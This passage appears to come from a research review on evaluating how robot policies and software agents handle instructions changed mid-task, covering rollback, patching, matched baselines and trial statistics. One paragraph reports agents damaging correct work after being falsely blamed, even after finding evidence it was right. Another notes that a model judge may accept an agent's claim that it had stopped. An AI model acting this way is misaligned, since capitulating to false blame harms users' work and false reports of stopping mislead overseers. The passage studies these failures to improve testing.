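Restarting is simplest for the model because it can work from a clean request, but the effects of the agent's earlier actions remain. An agent that restarts the dinner plan without checking its earlier bookings could pay for hotels in two cities. Restarting also discards more work the later the change comes. In a simulation by Zhai and colleagues that replaced the language model with a script, a restart discarded 5.3 finished steps when the change came just after the first compensable or irreversible action and 7.7 when it came after all such actions. Rolling back discarded 0.5 and 2.1 steps, respectively. A system such as RETIRE can avoid some of the repeated computation, but not the repeated steps.

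Patching preserves the most work, but the agent has to update everything the change affects, which the map agent in InterruptBench failed to do. An agent can also patch work that was already correct. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a message falsely blamed agents for a problem with work they had done correctly, and they damaged that work in up to 60% of runs. Stronger models often did so even after finding evidence that the work was right. An agent should therefore confirm a user's report of a mistake before changing anything, but it can apply a new preference without this check.

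A model's ordinary test scores may not show how well it can patch work already done. *Recovery-Bench* starts agents in the middle of failed attempts and finds that they perform markedly differently there than on fresh tasks. GPT-5 did relatively poorly on fresh command-line tasks but much better when recovering from earlier mistakes.

Rolling back works best where the agent can reverse its steps exactly, as with files under version control. It is less dependable for physical work, as the limits of SwitchVLA's reversed motions show. It also requires software that few agents have. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

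For the dinner in Porto, the best response combines all three. The agent can start the hotel search afresh, restore the version of the schedule from before it added the Lisbon details, and patch the guest list by sending each person a correction. It should ask the user before paying a large cancellation fee, because the user may prefer to keep the dinner in Lisbon rather than pay it.

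## What makes a test of mid-task responsiveness credible?

A success rate alone can't show why a robot failed to follow a revised instruction. The robot may have ignored the instruction, lacked the skill, started from a position that made success impossible, or still been finishing an action chunk planned before the revision. Researchers need matched baselines to separate these explanations. These are comparison runs that differ from the test run only in whether, or when, the revised instruction arrives.

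### Can the policy do both tasks without a switch?

In the mock-kitchen trials by Chen and colleagues, π0.5 completed 7% of switches before fine-tuning. It completed only 21% of the tasks even without a switch, so the 7% is weak evidence about how it responds to new instructions.

To rule out this problem, Chen and colleagues assume that a policy is competent at every task before they interpret a failed switch:

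Pr[P_k(s) ≥ α] ≥ 1 − δ for every task k.

Here s is a random state from the demonstrations of task k, and P_k(s) is the policy's chance of completing the task from that state. With α = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, for example, the policy must have at least an 80% chance of success from at least 90% of those states. The evidence given is that all three policies score above 90% on LIBERO-Goal, but those scores come from the standard starting arrangements, so they don't establish competence from mid-task states.

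A second baseline interrupts the robot in the same way but repeats the old instruction. *DeRail* includes this control for three LIBERO-Goal tasks. OpenVLA-OFT took 25 actions, replanned under the same instruction and completed the tasks in 94%, 96% and 100% of trials, with 50 trials per task. Replanning mid-task evidently did little harm.

The scripts for *DeRail*'s main CALVIN test also produced 80 no-switch controls for each range of switching steps, but the published results leave them out. These controls would be useful because a script, not the policy, chose the arm's starting positions. If a policy couldn't continue the old task from those positions, its failures to switch might be due to an unfamiliar pose.

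Jang and colleagues include a condition that rewords the instruction without changing the task. A mid-task version of this control would detect a policy that reacts to any new text, whatever it means.

Even a policy that passes these checks may be told to switch to a task that is impossible from its current state. A script or a human operator can show that the new task is feasible by completing it from the same state. Liu and colleagues did this for stopping. They used a scripted hold to choose tasks for SAFI, so a policy's failure on those tasks couldn't be because holding was unsuitable.

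### When should the instruction change?

A test that changes the instruction at only one point in the task can make the same policy look responsive or unresponsive, depending on the point chosen. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 followed 90.0% of new instructions given at step 10 and 17.8% of those given at step 60. A test should therefore cover moments before contact, during a grasp and after release.

Because policies move at different speeds, researchers should also record how far the gripper is from the original target object when the instruction changes, and whether the gripper is touching anything.

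Each switching time also needs enough runs. Chen and colleagues use 10 rollouts for each combination of state and new instruction. If a state counted as steerable when at least 8 of the 10 succeeded, a state with a true success rate of 60% would still pass about 17% of the time. Averages over many states vary much less, so the overall score is more reliable than any single cell of the matrix. Mutual information between instruction and action can help researchers choose which states to test, but it can't replace the rollouts.

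For web agents, Zou and colleagues time the message as a fraction of the agent's own uninterrupted run. This adjusts for run length but not for progress. If the message comes at the 60% point, an agent that wandered for 30 actions in its uninterrupted run receives it after action 18, even if it has achieved nothing by then.

### Should every policy start from the same state?

In an online test, the policy itself works on the old task until the instruction changes. In an offline test, every policy starts from the same saved states. *DeRail* uses both.

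The LIBERO-Goal test is online, meaning the instruction changes while the policy is running, and it uses 90 episodes at each switching time. The states at the switch are realistic because the policy reaches them itself, but a faster policy may face a harder switch at the same step because it is further into the original task. This matters less when comparing two run-time methods on the same policy, since the robot behaves the same way until the switch.

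The main CALVIN test is offline. It combines 20 object arrangements, four old tasks and three possible new tasks for each old task, giving 240 episodes in each range. Every policy faces the same situations, but no policy has acted on the old instruction, so the test can't detect problems caused by a policy's memory of that instruction.

*DeRail* also ran an online version on CALVIN with the same four tasks. The online rates below are approximate because they are calculated from its published counts of failures and wrong tasks.

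| Policy (success, %) | Steps 9–15, online / offline | Steps 15–21, online / offline | Steps 21–27, online / offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 8 / 11.3 | 10 / 5.4 | 8 / 0.0 |
| π0 | 12 / 22.1 | 2 / 6.7 | under 1 / 0.0 |
| π0.5 | 15 / 23.3 | 6 / 5.8 | under 1 / 0.8 |

The two protocols lead to different conclusions about OpenVLA-OFT. Offline, its success falls to zero as the switch comes later. Online, its success stays at 8% to 10%. In the middle range, it completes 24 of 240 online switches, while π0 completes 5. Perhaps OpenVLA-OFT's own approach leaves the arm farther from the old object than the script does. Measuring the gripper's position at each online switch would help test that explanation.

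The takeover test for SAFI combines features of both protocols. Liu and colleagues saved states from the original policy's successful runs and started all the edited policies from them, so the states are realistic and identical across policies. But none of the states come from runs in which the original policy had already badly mishandled the task, which is when a user may be most likely to step in.

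### Should the test clear old actions and memory?

If the software discards old action chunks and clears the policy's memory when the instruction changes, the test measures how the model responds to the new instruction from its current position. Keeping both tests the system a user would actually have. *DeRail* clears both, so its results can't show how much leftover actions or memory would worsen the response.

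Actions left over from the old instruction could make a large difference. In *DeRail*, π0 predicts 50 actions at a time, but the robot carries out only five before the policy predicts again. A robot that carried out all 50, at 20 steps a second, could continue with the old task for up to 2.5 seconds after the user spoke. It is best to run the test both with and without the leftover actions, since the gap between the two results measures their effect.

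Researchers should also record the exact text that reaches the model. Jang and colleagues found that one software library replaces an empty instruction for GR00T N1.7 with "Perform the task." Someone who used the library to test the robot without an instruction would have given it one by accident.

### Comparing like with like

Jang and colleagues run every condition from the same 200 starting states, with the same random seeds for the scene and the policy. Only the instruction differs, so they can compare outcomes state by state.

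In one test, NVIDIA's version of GR00T N1.7 received the instruction for a particular task, then an empty instruction in the same states. It completed the task only with the instruction in 183 states, and only without it in 1 state. The other 16 states had the same outcome both times, so they don't help distinguish the conditions. By McNemar's test, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 183 to 1 would be practically zero if the instruction made no difference.

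Paired tests still need repeated runs. Jang and colleagues found that overall rates were stable across four seeds for the policy's random noise, but that the outcome from a single starting state often changed. In *DeRail*, with 90 episodes, steering improved π0.5's success at step 25 by 2.2, 18.9, 11.1, 10.0 and 10.0 percentage points across five seeds. A researcher who used only the first seed might have concluded that steering hardly worked, and one who used only the second might have estimated nearly twice the average benefit.

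### What should a test record besides success?

Software should check the goals of every task in the scene, as Jang and colleagues do after each step. With an empty instruction, their fine-tuned GR00T completed one of the ten tasks in 63.0% of episodes, but it completed the task that belonged to the starting arrangement in only 6.5%. Checking only that task would have suggested that the robot usually did nothing. After a switch, checking every task also shows whether the robot finished the cancelled task or a third task that nobody requested.

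A robot can also move a long way without completing a task or touching anything. When told to "do something", SmolVLA touched nothing in 153 of 200 episodes, but its arm moved at least 5 cm in every one of them. At its farthest, the arm was a median of 42 cm from its starting point.

*DeRail* measures movement after a stop instruction in two ways:

path length = Σ ‖p_t − p_(t−1)‖, and displacement = ‖p_H − p_0‖.

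Here p_0 is the gripper's position at the switch and p_H is its position H steps later. An arm that trembles, or swings out and returns, can have a long path but little displacement. In the "remain still" test, the average displacement after 100 steps was 23.20 cm, a little over half the average path length.

Reaction time is harder to define, because the robot may begin to turn long before it reaches the new object. One option is to compare the test run with a no-switch run from the same state and find the first action that differs by more than a threshold, which should allow for the policy's normal randomness. Jang and colleagues calibrated their gate this way. They sampled ten action chunks under the same instruction from each of 50 states and set the threshold so that 95% of the differences between them fell below it. The same calibration could be used to measure reaction time, though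 an early turn wouldn't prove that the robot could complete the new task.

If the robot is holding an object, the test should also track that object. In the SAFI experiments on two LIBERO suites, the policy that Liu and colleagues trained to return home still held the object at the end of 98.8% of takeovers, but it had moved the object 27.6 cm on average. SAFI still held the object in 97.3% of takeovers and moved it only 3.1 cm.

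A policy can have a low completion rate because it has lost control. After training by gradient ascent, OpenVLA-OFT completed the prohibited task in only 12.2% of takeovers. But in every takeover, it sent commands at the controller's limit in at least 5% of steps.

These measures are most informative when researchers report them together for each run. On LIBERO-Spatial, the policy trained with NPO-RT completed the prohibited task in 45.4% of takeovers and had a drop or fall in 20.3%. From these two figures alone, the share of runs with neither problem could be from 34% to 55%. The joint results show that it was 37.3%.

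Recording should continue after the robot completes a task, since it may drop or knock over something later. Longer recording can also reveal failures to stop, as it did when SAFI gradually lost its hold on a bowl.

Tests of software agents need equivalent checks. Checking answers, as InterruptBench does, is enough for most questions about websites, but a test in which the agent's actions have lasting effects should also check for duplicate orders, outdated messages and changes the user never requested.

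### Does the new message change the right answer?

An agent can ignore an update and still succeed if the old answer is also correct for the new request. Zou and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring that leaving out any update would change the correct answer. Their no-update baseline suggests that this requirement worked for revisions but not for many of the retractions.

This affects how similar the three kinds of update appear. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well on all three overall, but on the tasks it failed without the update, it completed 49% of additions, 53% of revisions and 36% of retractions. The 36% may be too low, because the retraction tasks that Opus completed without the update were probably the easier ones. It would be better for the researchers to check directly, before running any agents, by submitting the correct answer to the altered request and confirming that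 the checker rejects it.

The no-update baseline measures how much the message helped. Measuring how much the interruption hurt requires a third run, in which the agent receives the full request from the start:

benefit of the update = success with the update − success without it;

cost of the interruption = success with the full request from the start − success with the update.

For Opus on additions, the benefit was 55.2 − 13.3 = 41.9 percentage points. We don't know how much the interruption lowered its score, because Zou and colleagues didn't run the third condition. If Opus would have scored 57% with the full request from the start, the interruption lowered its score by about 2 points; if it would have scored 75%, the drop was about 20 points. The third run should have the same total limit on actions, or the comparison will also reflect the different limits.

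The StateForge experiments by Zhang and colleagues included a full-request condition. Both those experiments and *SWE-Touch* had controls that separated the effect of a change from the effect of extra messages.

### Model judges and simulated users

Zou and colleagues score the agents with fixed rules instead of model judges. Rules give the same result every time, but they can miss how an agent reached its final state, as happened with the robot that kept walking in the HODAgent test.

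A model judge may treat an agent's claim that it has stopped as proof, so it should receive the record of actions as well as the agent's messages. It may also give higher scores to work by a similar model, which is a concern for StreamBench, where one copy of DeepSeek scored another's work. Researchers should hide from the judge which method produced each run and compare a sample of its decisions with people's, much as Li and colleagues checked the contact labels for SwitchVLA.

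In InterruptBench, Opus wrote all the simulated user's messages in advance, so every agent received the same updates. But Opus was also one of the models tested, and its wording may suit Claude models better than others. A simulated user with prewritten messages also can't answer questions, so a test built this way can't give an agent credit for sensibly asking whether "cancel" means "undo".

A live simulated user can answer questions, but it may reveal information too early, like the *AgentChangeBench* customer who mentioned both goals in the first message. Researchers should check the transcripts for such leaks and exclude those runs from any measure of adaptation.

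### How many trials are enough?

With few trials, a large difference in success rates can be due to chance. A common way to show the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval. For an observed success rate p in n trials, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Trials | Interval if half succeed | Interval if none succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24–76% | 0–28% |
| 20 | 30–70% | 0–16% |
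| 90 | 40–60% | 0–4% |
| 240 | 44–56% | 0–2% |

*DeRail* ran 20 physical trials in each condition. The p-values below come from Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if steering had no effect.

| Switch | Without steering | With steering | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue to red, step 20 | 7/20 | 13/20 | 0.11 |
| Red to blue, step 20 | 7/20 | 15/20 | 0.025 |
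| Blue to red, step 30 | 2/20 | 10/20 | 0.014 |
| Red to blue, step 30 | 6/20 | 14/20 | 0.026 |

In the first row, the Wilson intervals are 18–57% without steering and 43–82% with it. They overlap widely, so this row alone is weak evidence that steering helped. Overlap alone isn't a reliable test, though. The second row's intervals, 18–57% and 53–89%, also overlap slightly, but a difference that large would be unlikely if steering had no effect.

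Pooling all four rows gives 22 successes out of 80 without steering and 52 out of 80 with it. The intervals are now 19–38% and 54–75%, which don't overlap. But pooling mixes two directions and two switching times, so neither rate describes any particular kind of switch. In an unbalanced test, pooling could also create a false difference. If most steered trials had used the earlier switch, for example, steering would have looked better than it was. *DeRail* avoids that problem by running the same number of trials in every condition.

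A stratified test makes better use of these data by comparing steered and unsteered trials within each row and then combining the four comparisons. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, a standard stratified test, gives a p-value below 0.0001. The trials are therefore strong evidence that steering helps this robot on these two tasks, though the size of the benefit in each condition remains uncertain.

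The researchers published only totals, though the results for each pair of matched trials would have been informative. In the first row, successes rose from 7 without steering to 13 with it. Steering could have turned six failures into successes and changed nothing else (p = 0.03 by McNemar's test), or it could have turned 13 failures into successes and all seven successes into failures (p = 0.26).

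Smaller effects take many more trials to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 35% to 65%, a researcher needs roughly 40 to 50 unpaired trials per method. Detecting a rise from 34% to 44%, about what steering achieved for π0.5 at step 25, would take around 370 per method.

Formulas that treat every episode as independent overstate how much information comes from repeating the same few tasks, because starting states from the same task tend to give similar results. Under an empty instruction, Fast-WAM completed a task in 61 of 200 episodes, which would give an interval of about 25–37% if the episodes were independent. Jang and colleagues instead estimated the interval by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks, then random starting states within each task. Their interval is 21.5–40.5%, about 50% wider.

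Rollouts of one trained policy can't show how much results vary between training runs. Researchers who test a training method should therefore train the policy several times, as Jang and colleagues did in their hold-still experiments.

Researchers should also choose a method's settings on episodes they don't use for evaluation. Liu and colleagues selected each version of SAFI using ten starting states per task, then tested it on forty others. For the simpler steering that uses only the cancelled instruction, *DeRail* reports the best result from five steering strengths, all tried on the evaluation episodes, so the reported 35.4% success rate may be slightly too high.

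Safety claims need the most trials because the failures that matter may be rare. VITA-E stopped in all 30 emergency-stop trials, but the Wilson interval extends down to 89%, so the robot might fail about one stop in nine. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time would take about 300 successful stops in a row.

### A minimal protocol for robots

1. Run each task alone. Report switches separately for any task that the policy completes less than 90% of the time.
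2. Test switches in both directions between tasks, including some that need the same object and some that don't. Include an instruction to stop.
3. Change the instruction at four or more times, covering the approach, the grasp and the period after release. Record the gripper's position and contacts at each switch.
4. Let the policy reach these states itself, and save them. From each one, run the new instruction, the old instruction and a reworded version of the old instruction with the same seeds.
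5. Run the test once with old actions and memory cleared, and once with the software as users would have it.
6. For each run, record whether the robot completed the new task or any other task, how soon it reacted, how far it moved, and whether it dropped or disturbed anything. Keep recording for a fixed time after it finishes.
7. In simulation, use at least 90 episodes per switching time and several seeds. On a physical robot, use at least 40 trials per method and match the object positions.
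8. Choose all settings on separate episodes, and publish the outcome of every run.

### A minimal protocol for agents

1. Write updates that add, correct and retract requirements, as well as some that pause or cancel the task. Where an update changes the answer, confirm that the checker rejects the old one.
2. Run each task without the update, with the update, and with the full request from the start. Add a run with a harmless message, such as "thanks, looks good so far", at the same point as the update.
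3. Send the update early and late, while a tool is running, and just after an action that the agent can't fully undo.
4. Log when the user sent the message, when the model received it, when the model requested each action and when each action took effect.
5. Check everything that the agent could have changed, including work from before the update. Count duplicate actions, outdated results and actions that took effect after a stop.
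6. Use fixed rules wherever possible. If a model judges the rest, hide the condition from it and have people check a sample of its decisions.
7. Run each task several times, compare the conditions task by task, and report each kind of update separately.
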